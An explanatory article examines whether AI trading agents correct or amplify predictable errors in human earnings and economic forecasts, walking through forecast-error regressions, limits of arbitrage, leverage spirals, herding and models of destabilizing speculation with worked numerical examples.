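# AI trading agents, predictable human forecast errors and systemic risk

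## How a predictable forecast error becomes a trade

AI trading agents are programs that use machine learning to forecast markets, choose trades, or both. Prices in those markets depend heavily on human forecasts. Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast company earnings, economists forecast inflation and interest rates, and investors trade partly on those forecasts. Many of the forecasts turn out wrong, and decades of research have found patterns in the errors. A program that learns such a pattern can trade on it. Economists and regulators disagree about what happens when many programs do so.

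Investors who rely on a bad forecast can push an asset's market price away from its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the income it will produce. The gap between the two is called a mispricing, and a better-informed trader can profit from it.

### Testing a forecast for predictable errors

A forecast error is the actual outcome minus the forecast. If analysts expect a company to earn 5.50 dollars a share and it earns 5.30, the error is −0.20. One miss proves little, because surprises happen. An error is predictable only if information available when the forecaster made the forecast foretells it. The usual way to look for this is a test that the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015. It relies on something every forecaster certainly knew at the time, which is how far the forecast had just changed:

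error = β₀ + β₁ × revision + noise

The revision is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same outcome. A slope (β₁) of zero means that revisions do not predict the errors that follow. With a positive slope, outcomes tend to be higher than forecasts that were just raised and lower than forecasts that were just lowered. The forecasters revised in the right direction but too little, so they underreacted to the news. A negative slope means that they revised too much, or overreacted.

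The answer depends on whether the equation uses individual forecasts or their average. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested American surveys of professional forecasters and found that individuals mostly overreacted while their average forecast mostly underreacted. Both can happen at once when forecasters hear different news. Suppose two unrelated pieces of news add up to the change in an outcome, and each of two forecasters hears a different one. Each overreacts, revising by 1.3 for every 1.0 of news. If both pieces equal +1, the outcome rises by 2 but the average forecast rises by only 1.3, so the average is too low by 0.7 and its slope is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Relative to the news they heard, each forecaster overshot by 0.3 on a revision of 1.3, a slope of about −0.23. For nominal GDP, Bordalo and colleagues estimated slopes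 of 0.56 for the average forecast and −0.22 for individual forecasts.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) shows that a sensible statistical forecaster who sees only noisy signals can also produce a slope other than zero, so such a slope does not prove that forecasters are irrational. Noise in the signals pushes the slope down, while regularization, the standard technique of damping a model's response to its data to reduce its overall error, pushes it up. A trader can ignore the cause as long as the pattern lasts.

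### A worked trade

Suppose the average forecast of a company's earnings for next year rises from 5.00 to 5.50 dollars a share, and past data give a slope of −0.4 and an intercept (β₀) of zero. The revision is 0.50, so the predicted error is −0.4 × 0.50 = −0.20, and the best estimate of earnings is 5.30. Investors who accept the analysts' forecast and pay 20 times earnings will value the share at 110 dollars. At the same multiple, earnings of 5.30 support a price of 106.

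The trade is a short sale. The trader borrows shares, sells them at 110, and plans to buy them back and return them after the company reports earnings. If they are 5.30 and the price drops to 106, the trader gains 4 dollars a share, minus costs.

The trade can fail in several ways. The regression gives an average, and this company may earn 5.60, in which case the share is worth 112 and the trader loses 2. The multiple may also change. If it rises to 22, the share trades at 116.60 and the trader loses 6.60, even if the company earns exactly the predicted 5.30. Other investors may already discount the analysts' optimism, in which case the share never reaches 110.

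The assumed slope of −0.4 may be wrong. It is near the negative end of Bordalo and colleagues' estimates for individuals, which run from about −0.6 to +0.3 and are for economic series. For company earnings, the studies they review find overreaction in forecasts of long-term growth but underreaction in individual analysts' forecasts one year ahead. If the true slope here were +0.2, expected earnings would be 5.60 and the right trade would be to buy. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (Frydman and Stillwagon, 2021) also found that the slopes for individual inflation forecasters were unstable over time, so a program that learned the pattern from one decade may lose money in the next.

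### Arbitrage and its limits

Arbitrage, in the broad sense that includes risky trades, means trading against a mispricing to profit when the price corrects. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from fundamental value must lose money, because on average they buy high and sell low. On this view, better-informed traders take the other side, push prices back and eventually force the mistaken speculators out of the market.

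The short sale above would help to correct the price in this way, because heavy selling pushes the share from 110 towards 106. The amount by which an order moves the price is its price impact, and an asset is liquid if traders can buy or sell it easily without moving its price. Price impact is also a cost to the trader. A fund that sells so many shares that it receives only 108 on average loses half its expected profit, even before paying commissions and the fee for borrowing the shares.

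A larger obstacle is that the gap may widen before it closes. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, illustrate this with two futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver German government bonds on a later date. They assume the contracts are identical, but one trades at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts up 6,500 marks as a deposit. The two prices must meet by the delivery date, so the profit looks certain. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 marks at once. An arbitrageur with enough cash can pay and wait, but one without it has to close the trade at a loss, despite correctly predicting that the prices would meet.

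Most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money, and clients who cannot follow the strategy judge it by its results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a single number, *a*, measures how strongly clients react to those results. Suppose a fully invested fund of 100 million dollars loses 10%. If *a* is 1, clients leave the remaining 90 million in the fund. If *a* is 2, they withdraw another 10 million, leaving 80 million. The fund loses capital just when the mispricing has grown and betting against it has become more profitable. Managers who expect such withdrawals bet less from the start.

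In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) describe a related danger, that noise traders, who mistake worthless signals for information, may become still more extreme in their beliefs before they correct them. An arbitrageur with a short horizon cannot wait for the correction. In the model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend, yet the price of one fluctuates because anyone who buys it today must sell it tomorrow to people whose mood nobody can predict. The result depends on the mistake affecting the whole market. If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, arbitrageurs could spread their bets and eliminate the mispricings. Trading should therefore remove an error about one company's earnings more easily than an error about the whole economy.

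### Leverage, forced selling and systemic risk

Borrowed money makes all of this more dangerous. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's lecture slides, *Market & Funding Liquidity*, give the example of a trader who buys a share at 100 with 90 of borrowed money. The trader's own 10 is the margin, and the position is ten times that, a leverage of ten. If the price falls by 5%, the share is worth 95 but the debt is still 90, so the trader has lost half their capital. If the lender still requires a margin of 10%, the remaining 5 can support a position of only 50, and the trader has to sell 45 of the 95. If the lender raises the margin to 20%, the trader has to sell 70. The trader has to make these forced sales whatever they think the asset is worth.

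Forced sales push the price down further, so others who hold the same asset lose money and have to sell too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. A margin spiral can happen at the same time, because lenders who cannot tell bad news from a temporary shortage of buyers ask for more margin when prices fall. In October 1987, the margin on one type of futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Short sellers face the same problem when prices rise. Someone who sold the share in the worked trade at $110 with a 10% margin put up $11, and loses $10 of it if the price rises to $120. Buying the share back to close the position then pushes the price even further above $106.

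A mispriced share is not enough to cause a financial crisis. If a share trades at 110 when it is worth 106, some buyers overpay and some capital goes to the wrong company, but banks keep lending and people keep getting paid. Even a flash crash, a very fast and deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours, can leave the rest of the system intact. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority defines *systemic risk* as the risk of disruption that could seriously damage both the financial system and the real economy. The possible causes of such damage listed in the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) include runs, in which investors suddenly pull their money out of a whole class of institutions, and the breakdown of a market that others need.

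The size of an initial loss is a poor predictor of the losses that follow. Brunnermeier and Pedersen estimate that American subprime mortgages lost several hundred billion dollars in 2007–2008, about 5% of the value of the stock market. Stock market losses eventually passed 8 trillion dollars because the mortgage losses had fallen mainly on institutions with high leverage and short-term funding.

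### Herding and correlated trading

Spirals are worse when many traders hold the same positions, and traders can arrive at the same positions in different ways. One way is by copying each other, which Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call herding in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. An investor herds if they would have stayed out but buy because they see others buying. The paper gives an example in which 20 of 100 investors think an investment is worthwhile and 80 do not. If a few of the 20 happen to choose first, some of the 80 may take those purchases as evidence and follow, until most of the 100 have bought something they would have avoided if they had pooled their information.

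This kind of copying can be rational. In the model behind the example, investors decide in turn whether to buy, each with a private signal that is right more than half the time. Once purchases outnumber refusals by two, the next investor does best to buy regardless of their own signal, so later purchases add no new information. If signals are right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time.

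Trading is correlated when many traders act the same way at the same time, whether or not they copy one another. When interest rates rise, thousands of investors may sell shares because each has read the same announcement. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, since everyone is responding sensibly to real news. But a thousand trading programs that share a flaw in their training data could all make the same mistake without observing one another. Their correlated trading would not be efficient, and a rule against copying would not prevent it.

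### Three kinds of AI trader

The simplest AI trading agent is a statistical forecaster whose output feeds a trading rule. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes one that Francesco Bianchi and colleagues built. Their model forecasts the stock market's return from economic data and newspaper text. The rule holds the market when its forecast return is higher than that of Treasury bills, and holds the bills otherwise. Such a system can also target human errors directly. In *Man vs. Machine Learning* (2023), van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira subtract a machine forecast of each company's earnings from the analysts' forecast. A large positive gap indicates that analysts are too optimistic, and the paper links these biases to differences in later stock returns. A trading rule can use this measurement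 by selling the stocks of the companies with the largest positive gaps.

A reinforcement-learning trader develops its own strategy through trial, error and reward. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, contrasts this with ordinary algorithmic trading, where programs follow instructions that people wrote. A reinforcement-learning trader needs no built-in knowledge of analysts or overreaction. If short sales after sharp price rises keep making money, it will make more of them. It may instead learn that buying into the rise is more profitable. In simulations that Goldstein describes, programs of this kind profited from positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

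Goldstein's experiments use Q-learning, a common form of the method. The program keeps a table that estimates how profitable each action is in each situation. Suppose the entry for selling short after a price jump is 1.00, and the program makes that trade and earns 4.00. If new experience has a weight of 0.1, the entry becomes 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 4.00 = 1.30. (The full formula also counts the value of the best action in the next situation.) The program usually picks the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries another at random in case the table is wrong. It does this less often as its estimates improve.

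An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with tools and the authority to decide or place trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes agents that decide whether to buy, hold or sell from agents that search text and data for signals that predict returns. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents report on company news and the wider economy, and a coordinator uses the reports to set how much of each stock to hold and how much cash to keep. The system's paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the return is not evidence of a language model's skill. An LLM agent could exploit an overreaction by comparing analysts' reports with the company's accounts and identifying where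 the reports are too optimistic, but it could also repeat the analysts' error and buy.

### The question and four answers to it

Some argue that AI traders profit by betting against human forecast errors, which removes those errors from prices. Others argue that AI traders can earn more by encouraging the errors and selling before the price turns. A third group worries mainly that traders who rely on similar models will sell together and deepen crashes, which could turn a common mistake into a systemic crisis. Sceptics reply that AI still has only a limited role in trading, and that existing rules, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, keep the danger small.

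## The view that AI traders correct human errors

Friedman argued that speculators push prices towards fundamental value as they pursue profit, and the most optimistic view of AI traders applies this argument to machines. Human arbitrageurs have always corrected some mispricing, but supporters expect AI to correct far more because a program can check the forecasts for every listed company each day, at a cost that keeps falling.

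### How competition closes the gap

In the worked trade, a share costs 110 dollars but its expected earnings justify only 106. Suppose every million shares sold short lowers the price by 1 dollar, and all sellers receive the final price. A single trader who knows about the error makes the most profit by selling 2 million shares. The price then falls to 108, which leaves half of the mispricing in place. The trader earns 2 dollars a share, or 4 million dollars, once the price reaches 106. Selling more would reduce the profit, because each extra share lowers the price received for all the others.

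Competitors remove more of it. If N traders know about the error, and each sells the most profitable number of shares given what the others sell, the remaining mispricing in dollars is

gap = 4 / (N + 1)

If three traders sell a million shares each, the price falls to 107 and each earns 1 million dollars. If nine traders sell 400,000 each, the price falls to 106.40 and each earns only 160,000 dollars. Nine traders leave a fifth of the gap that a lone trader leaves, and each earns a twenty-fifth as much. On this view, shrinking profits are a sign that AI traders are doing something useful.

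### Evidence that the errors exist and affect prices

The mechanism matters only if forecast errors are predictable and investors believe the forecasts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues looked for both in US data from 1986 to 2019. They forecast earnings with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether last period's earnings were above a threshold, and predicts the average earnings of past companies with the same answers. The forest had 2,000 trees, each trained on a random 1% of the data so that their errors would differ. The inputs were each company's past earnings and share price, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the wider economy and the analysts' own forecasts.

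Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and mostly more so the further ahead they forecast. The first three rows below cover quarterly earnings and the last two cover annual earnings.

| Forecast horizon | Average actual earnings per share | Analysts' average overshoot | Overshoot relative to earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.291 | $0.028 | 10% |
| Two quarters | $0.323 | $0.053 | 16% |
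| Three quarters | $0.341 | $0.072 | 21% |
| One year | $1.167 | $0.154 | 13% |
| Two years | $1.387 | $0.384 | 28% |

To test whether investors shared this optimism, van Binsbergen and colleagues ranked shares each month by how far the analysts' forecasts exceeded the machine's. The fifth of shares with the least inflated forecasts returned 1.46 percentage points a month more than the fifth with the most inflated.

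Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced that return to look-ahead bias, meaning the test used information nobody had at the time of the forecast. When they removed the bias, the strategy's abnormal return disappeared, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. Simple linear models forecast earnings just as accurately and made better trading profits. This bias does not affect the overshoots in the table, because they compare analysts' forecasts directly with outcomes.

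Company managers may also trade on the errors. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the companies with the most inflated forecasts issued about 6% more of their total shares in a year than those with the least inflated. Managers know their own business, and issuing shares when the price is too high lets them sell an overvalued asset. The added supply also helps to correct the price. But the study ranked companies using the machine forecasts that Zhang and colleagues criticised, so the 6% is less certain than the overshoot.

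*Expectations Matter*, a study in *Management Science*, gives a more modest estimate of what machines can add. It found that 80% of the machine-learning forecasts it evaluated failed to beat the analysts. The most accurate one beat them consistently by correcting predictable biases, which were related mainly to the analysts' earlier errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price. Share prices already corrected for most of this bias, though some of the correction took up to nine months. The machine's advantage has narrowed in recent years but remains substantial for small companies. If investors already discount most of the analysts' optimism, AI traders have less error left to correct.

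Errors about the whole market appear to be larger. Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the market-forecasting model described in the previous section and presented it in *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*. "Prestakes" is their word for predictable mistakes. According to the NBER digest, they trained the model on data from 1970 to 2005 and tested it on 2005 to 2023, using only information available to investors at each date. The inputs included 92 macroeconomic indicators, 147 financial variables and about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. The model could depart from a survey forecast only if doing so had improved accuracy in the preceding period.

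The model's forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. For stock returns over the next year, it beat surveys of individual investors, finance chiefs and professional forecasters by 26% to 35%. The 2008 crisis shows why. Survey respondents mostly projected recent averages forward, while the model gave weight to measures of credit risk, the market for US government debt and surprises in Federal Reserve policy, all of which had moved sharply before earnings fell.

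Switching between the stock market and Treasury bills on the model's advice would have earned 4.6% a year after adjusting for risk, or 9% if the trader had also sold the market short when the model predicted a loss. Most of the gains came in turbulent periods, so both estimates depend on a few episodes. The returns also suggest that other traders had not removed these errors from prices by 2023. That fits De Long and colleagues' model, in which errors that affect the whole market are the hardest for traders to correct.

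### Evidence that trading removes the errors

A published error is easier to study, because we know when traders could learn about it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. They compared the returns of strategies based on these variables over three periods: in the original data, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication. At the average declines they found, a strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would then earn 0.74% a month until publication and 0.42% afterwards.

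The fall in returns before publication is the most that data mining could explain, because a pattern found by luck fails on new data whether or not anyone has read about it. Data mining here means testing so many patterns that some succeed by luck. That leaves a fall of at least 0.32 points, which McLean and Pontiff attribute to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell most for the strategies that had looked most profitable. They were higher for strategies concentrated in shares that were hard to trade or carried a lot of company-specific risk, where arbitrage is expensive.

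These results also bear on the common objection that the returns never came from mispricing. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI investing, warns that a predictable return may be compensation for risk, a sign of mispricing, or both. If the return were entirely compensation for risk, publishing an academic article about it should not make much of it disappear.

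It is harder to tell whether traders now remove errors faster. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that strategies published more recently lost more of their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, after publication. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in these losses. Faster arbitrage would produce this pattern, but they acknowledge that an increase in data mining as computing got cheaper would too.

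Studies of algorithmic trading are consistent with McLean and Pontiff's results. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2021 study of 42 stock markets in which algorithmic trading improved market quality and eliminated short-lived mispricings. It also cites Chordia and colleagues (2014), who found that daily profits from known patterns had almost vanished since the early 2000s. These studies cover algorithmic trading in general, so they cannot isolate the effect of programs that learn. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* also reports that its AI agent still earned abnormal daily returns, so two decades of automation had left some profitable errors in prices.

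There is little direct evidence that AI adoption has made markets less predictable. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng (2026) presents a model in which investors use AI to extract signals from the same data, and their trading erodes the mispricings that made the signals valuable. In the model, the market becomes harder to beat even though each forecast improves. Meng notes that investment performance weakened just as AI adoption accelerated, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

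*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) tested a similar idea in a simulated market whose traders forecast with neural networks. As more traders adopted the stronger network, the benefit of upgrading to it fell by 44%. In this model, extra computing power is valuable only if it reveals something that the price and the trader's other information do not. Once many competitors have traded on an analysis of public data, the price reveals much of that analysis to everyone, and repeating it is less profitable. Seeing the price improved the forecasts of observers with weak models, and this benefit grew by 12.4% as the stronger network spread. Some simulated markets of LLM agents also price assets more accurately, but none of these experiments can establish how much AI has changed real prices.

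### Correction has to pay

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to obtain. If they did, nobody could profit from obtaining it, so nobody would pay to do so, and prices could not reflect it. Some mispricing must remain so that the people who look for it can recover their costs.

In the example above, suppose that finding the analysts' error costs each trader 500,000 dollars for data, staff and computing. Four traders would earn 640,000 each before this cost, but a fifth would reduce everyone's earnings to about 444,000. So only four take part, and they leave a gap of 80 cents. If AI cuts the cost to 50,000 dollars, sixteen can trade profitably, and the gap shrinks to 24 cents. Supporters can therefore accept Grossman and Stiglitz's argument and still expect AI to improve prices, since the size of the remaining error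 depends on the cost of finding it. However, the gap shrinks proportionally less than the cost, with a 90% fall in cost removing only about 70% of the gap. Commissions, borrowing fees and the risk that the gap widens also limit how far it can shrink, and cheaper computing does not reduce them.

Shimao raises a more awkward problem. Cheaper analysis of public information may discourage trading on new information. Suppose that an investor visits a supplier and learns that a company's orders are strong. In Shimao's basic model, the strength of the investor's response to this private clue is

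response = β / (γ × v)

where β is how much the clue changes the forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains and γ is the investor's caution about risk.

Suppose an investor with γ = 1 ignores what the price reveals, and three sources of uncertainty each have a variance of 1: the company's condition after an analysis of the public record, the noise in the clue, and luck that nobody can foresee. Then β is 0.5, v is 1.5 and the response is 0.33. If a better AI model halves the variance left by the public record, β falls to 0.33, v to 1.33 and the response to 0.25. The investor forecasts better but trades less on the clue, which makes the visit to the supplier harder to detect in the price.

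In one of Shimao's simulated markets, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and to 2.07 after traders retrained their models on the new prices. A small test with language models produced a similar pattern. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous company data and then varied a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. When the data included past stock returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less than the older model's in response to changes in that estimate.

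Supporters can reply that predictable forecast errors come from misusing available information, and that better analysis of public records corrects this misuse. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI traders remove human errors, but it does not support the broader claim that AI makes prices more accurate in every respect. A price can be free of the analysts' bias and still fail to reflect the strong orders.

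### Learning traders can get in one another's way

The arithmetic of competition assumes that every trader knows the best trade, but a reinforcement-learning trader has to discover it. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tested how well such programs do this. They simulated a market for each of ten American stocks and estimated the demand of ordinary investors from real data. That demand tends to drift back towards normal after a shock, which makes returns partly predictable. Each program divided its money between the stock and a safe asset, but had no information about how prices formed or how far its own orders would move them. For comparison, the researchers calculated what perfectly informed, rational speculators would do.

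The programs learned the right kind of strategy. They bought more when public signals predicted higher returns, and took smaller positions when their own size would have moved the price too much. Their trading made returns less predictable and helped the market absorb temporary shocks. But as more programs joined, they fell further short of the rational speculators, because they traded too aggressively when they had many competitors. They also did not cut back enough as they grew larger. Prices remained more predictable, and reacted more to temporary shocks, than they would have with rational traders.

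The reason is that each program makes random trades while it learns, and these trades move the price. A program cannot distinguish the effect of its own order from that of another program's random trade. The more programs experiment at once, the noisier the data each one learns from.

A firm could avoid adding this noise by training its program on historical data instead of in the live market. But past prices do not respond to the program's orders, so the program would learn little about how its own orders move prices. Gufler and colleagues warn that tests on past data may therefore overstate both the profits of AI trading and its effect on the market. The programs still improved the market, so their results do not overturn the optimistic view, but they suggest that doubling the number of AI traders will achieve less than the simple formula predicts.

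### Analysts may know more when a shock begins

AI traders correct prices only when their forecasts are better than human forecasts. In *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, Ye (2025) found that analysts forecast near-term earnings significantly better than machine-learning models did at the onset of economic shocks such as recessions, currency crises and the COVID-19 pandemic. The study covered more than 200 shocks in 47 countries.

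Ye divides the difference between human and machine forecasts into bias, random noise and "soft information", meaning context and private knowledge that public data do not capture. When a shock begins, relationships in past data may stop holding, but an analyst may know which factory has closed or what the managers expect. This advantage was largest in emerging markets, where companies disclose less. It faded as the shock continued because the analysts' forecasts became more biased and noisier. Analysts did better than the algorithms early in the pandemic, but the algorithms overtook them as it continued and pessimism grew.

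A program that automatically bets against analysts could do harm when they cut their forecasts for good reasons. If the program treats the cut as an overreaction, it will buy overpriced shares. Its trades would slow the correction, and its owner would lose money.

One response is to use analysts' forecasts as an input to the model, not only as a target. Van Binsbergen and colleagues did this and found that the forecasts were among their model's most important inputs. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) found that combining human and machine forecasts of stock returns greatly reduced extreme errors. People did better on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, and the machine did better when there was a lot of clear information to process. A combined model still has to give analysts' forecasts more weight in the right situations, and there may be few past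 shocks from which to identify those situations.

Ye's results are compatible with those of Bianchi and colleagues, whose model beat human forecasters during the 2008 crisis, because the two studies tested different kinds of forecast. Ye's analysts had an advantage in forecasting individual companies' earnings over short periods that shrank at longer horizons. Bianchi and colleagues forecast earnings growth and returns for the whole American market, where public data already contained warning signs. AI traders are therefore more likely to correct a widespread mistake about the economy than to beat an analyst's forecast for one company in the first weeks of a crisis.

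### What the view predicts

If AI traders correct human errors, analysts may go on making the same mistakes while share prices stop following them. Researchers can check this by adapting the test from the previous section, replacing the forecast error with the share's later return. Where investors overreact along with analysts, an upward revision should predict poor returns. As AI trading spreads, it should predict them less well, even if it still predicts the analysts' error. The nine-month delay reported in *Expectations Matter* should also shorten, first in large companies whose shares are cheap to trade and later in small ones. If AI's role in trading is as limited as the sceptics believe, these changes should have little to do with how many traders use it.

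The direction of AI traders' trades is also evidence of whether they correct human errors. Traders that correct errors should sell while over-optimistic investors are pushing a price up, whereas speculators who ride a bubble buy during the rise and sell later. When prices fall without bad news, traders that correct errors should buy, which would make the fall smaller. If AI traders all sell instead, they deepen the kind of crash that critics fear when AI models are similar to each other.

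## The view that AI traders profit by making human errors worse

In the worked trade, a trader sells short a share worth 106 dollars at a price of 110, and expects to earn 4 dollars. A trader who knows that other investors are about to buy can earn more by buying first. If the other investors push the price to 118, the trader earns 8 dollars by selling the share, and can then sell short at 118 and earn another 12 as the price returns to 106. The initial purchase makes the mispricing worse. Critics of AI trading fear that programs rewarded only for profit will learn such plans and use them more widely than people do.

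The plan works only if other investors, known as positive-feedback traders, buy because the price has risen. Some of them extrapolate recent gains into the future, which is a predictable forecast error. Others use stop-loss orders, which produce the same pattern when prices fall, by selling automatically once a price drops to a set level.

### The 1990 model of feedback trading

Friedman's argument rules out profitable speculation that pushes prices away from fundamental value. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, built a model in which such speculation can be profitable, and the *Journal of Finance* published it in 1990. Arnold and Brunner, in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, restate the model in a form that is easy to solve. Three groups trade one share: informed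 speculators, feedback traders, and passive investors, who buy when the price is below what they think the share is worth and sell when it is above.

- Date 0: nobody has any news, and the price is v.
- Date 1: the speculators learn news that changes the share's expected value by Φ. The passive investors have not heard it yet.
- Date 2: the passive investors hear the news. The feedback traders buy β shares for every dollar by which the price rose between dates 0 and 1.
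- Date 3: the share pays v + Φ, plus or minus an element of luck that nobody could foresee.

For each dollar of difference between expected value and price, the passive investors want to hold α shares. By date 2 the speculators know no more than the passive investors and face the same risk, so they follow the same rule. The more these investors dislike risk, or the more luck matters, the smaller α is. Holdings are measured as departures from normal, so they must add up to zero at date 2:

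β(p₁ − p₀) + α(v + Φ − p₂) = 0

At date 1, the speculators can already work out the price at date 2. If it were going to be higher, they could make a certain profit by buying now, and their buying would raise p₁ until the two prices were equal. Writing p for both prices and v for p₀ gives

p = v + Φ × α / (α − β)

As long as β is positive but smaller than α, the fraction is greater than 1 and the price overshoots the news.

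Suppose v is 100 dollars, the news adds 10, α is 1 million shares and β is half a million.

| Date | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $120 |
| 2 | $110 | $120 |
| 3 (average payout) | $110 | $110 |

Without speculators, the price does not move until date 2, when the passive investors hear the news. The feedback traders respond only to the previous price change, which was zero, so they never buy. Their habit of chasing price rises does harm only if speculators push the price up first.

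If speculators make up half of the investors who are not feedback traders, they buy 10 million shares at date 1 from passive investors, who think 120 is far too much for a share worth 100. At date 2 the feedback traders want 10 million shares. The speculators sell all 10 million of theirs and short another 5 million, while the passive investors buy back 5 million. When the share pays 110, the feedback traders have lost 100 million dollars, and the speculators and the passive investors have gained 50 million each.

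The overshoot depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. The price reaches 112.50 when β is 0.2 million and 150 when β is 0.8 million. The number of speculators does not appear in the formula, because the model lets each of them buy as much as they like at date 1. Real speculators have limited capital, so a few of them could not move the price this far.

### What a lone speculator gains

In the example, the speculators compete to buy at date 1, so they pay 120, sell at 120 and make nothing on the rise. Their whole profit comes from the short sale. A trader without competitors can keep the gain from the rise.

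Suppose a single speculator buys x million shares at date 1 and sells them all at date 2. The purchase raises the price to 100 + x. The feedback traders respond to that rise, so the resale price is 110 + 0.5x, and the profit in millions of dollars is

profit = x × (10 − 0.5x)

The speculator does best by buying 10 million shares, which raises the price to 110, and selling them at 115 for a profit of 50 million dollars. Without feedback traders, the resale price would be 110 however many shares the speculator bought, so the best purchase would be 5 million shares, for a profit of 25 million dollars. The feedback traders' error therefore doubles both the purchase and the profit. Opposing the error would earn nothing here, because there is no error to oppose until somebody has raised the price.

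### Speculators can also calm the market

The result is fragile. When Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payout and keep everything else the same, the speculators prevent the overshoot that they cause in the shorter version. In the numerical example, the price without speculators is now 100 at date 1 and 110 at date 2, and then reaches 115 at date 3 because the feedback traders chase the rise to 110. With speculators, the price goes to 110 at date 1 and stays there. The feedback traders still buy at date 2, but the speculators can safely sell to them because they know the price will not change before date 3. By then the price has been flat for a period, so the feedback traders no longer want to buy.

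The price does not overreact if the feedback traders' memory is shorter than the wait for the payout, because by the last trading date they are no longer reacting to the price jump that came with the news. Arnold and Brunner conclude that speculation "most likely stabilizes prices". However, their speculators know exactly when the payout will come, unlike investors in a real bubble. The 1990 result fits best when investors chase the past year's returns and the truth about a company will come out next quarter, and fits badly when they chase the last few days' returns and the truth will take years to emerge.

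Another objection is to the word "bubble". In *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (2012), Arnold and Brunner point out that someone has to sell short the shares that the feedback traders buy. Short sellers need a reward for the risk that the payout turns out high, and the 10 dollars by which the price exceeds the average payout can be seen as that reward. The paper also shows that if feedback traders responded equally to all past price changes, the price would climb from 110 to 115 to 117.50 and on towards 120 dollars even without speculators, who would only make the rise happen sooner. Either way, the feedback traders still pay 120 dollars for a share that pays 110 on average.

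### Why informed traders delay selling

An informed trader who has ridden a price up has to decide when to get out. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models this decision. Its arbitrageurs have enough combined selling power to burst the bubble, but no single one can do it alone. According to Brunnermeier's lecture slides, the bubble bursts once a certain share of the arbitrageurs has left the market, and only those who leave before that point receive the pre-crash price. The arbitrageurs all know that the bubble will collapse, but not when.

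Suppose a share worth 100 dollars trades at 150 and rises by 3 dollars a week until enough arbitrageurs have sold, then drops to 100. Holding the share for another week earns 3 dollars if the bubble survives and loses 50 if it bursts. A trader who cares only about the average result should hold as long as the chance of a burst that week is below 3/53, or about 6%. At a price of 200 dollars, the limit is about 3%. So traders who are sure a share is overpriced can still have good reason to hold it, although the case for holding weakens as the price rises further above the share's value.

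The delay prolongs the bubble. The arbitrageurs could end it at once if they agreed on a day to sell, but they fail to coordinate. Minor news can also cause a crash out of proportion to the information it contains, because it gives everyone the same signal to sell.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The best-known evidence that informed traders behave this way comes from hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined what these funds held while technology shares soared and then collapsed around 2000. The funds invested heavily in technology shares rather than betting against the bubble. They profited from the rise and avoided much of the fall by cutting their holdings of shares that were about to drop. This timing suggests that they knew the shares were overpriced.

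Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) studied who bought and sold technology shares around the March 2000 peak. The shares had risen more than fivefold since 1997, and hedge funds had bought them more aggressively than any other kind of institution. When prices began to fall, institutions of all kinds sold, while individual investors bought faster. This resembles date 2 of the 1990 model, when speculators sell to less informed buyers near the peak.

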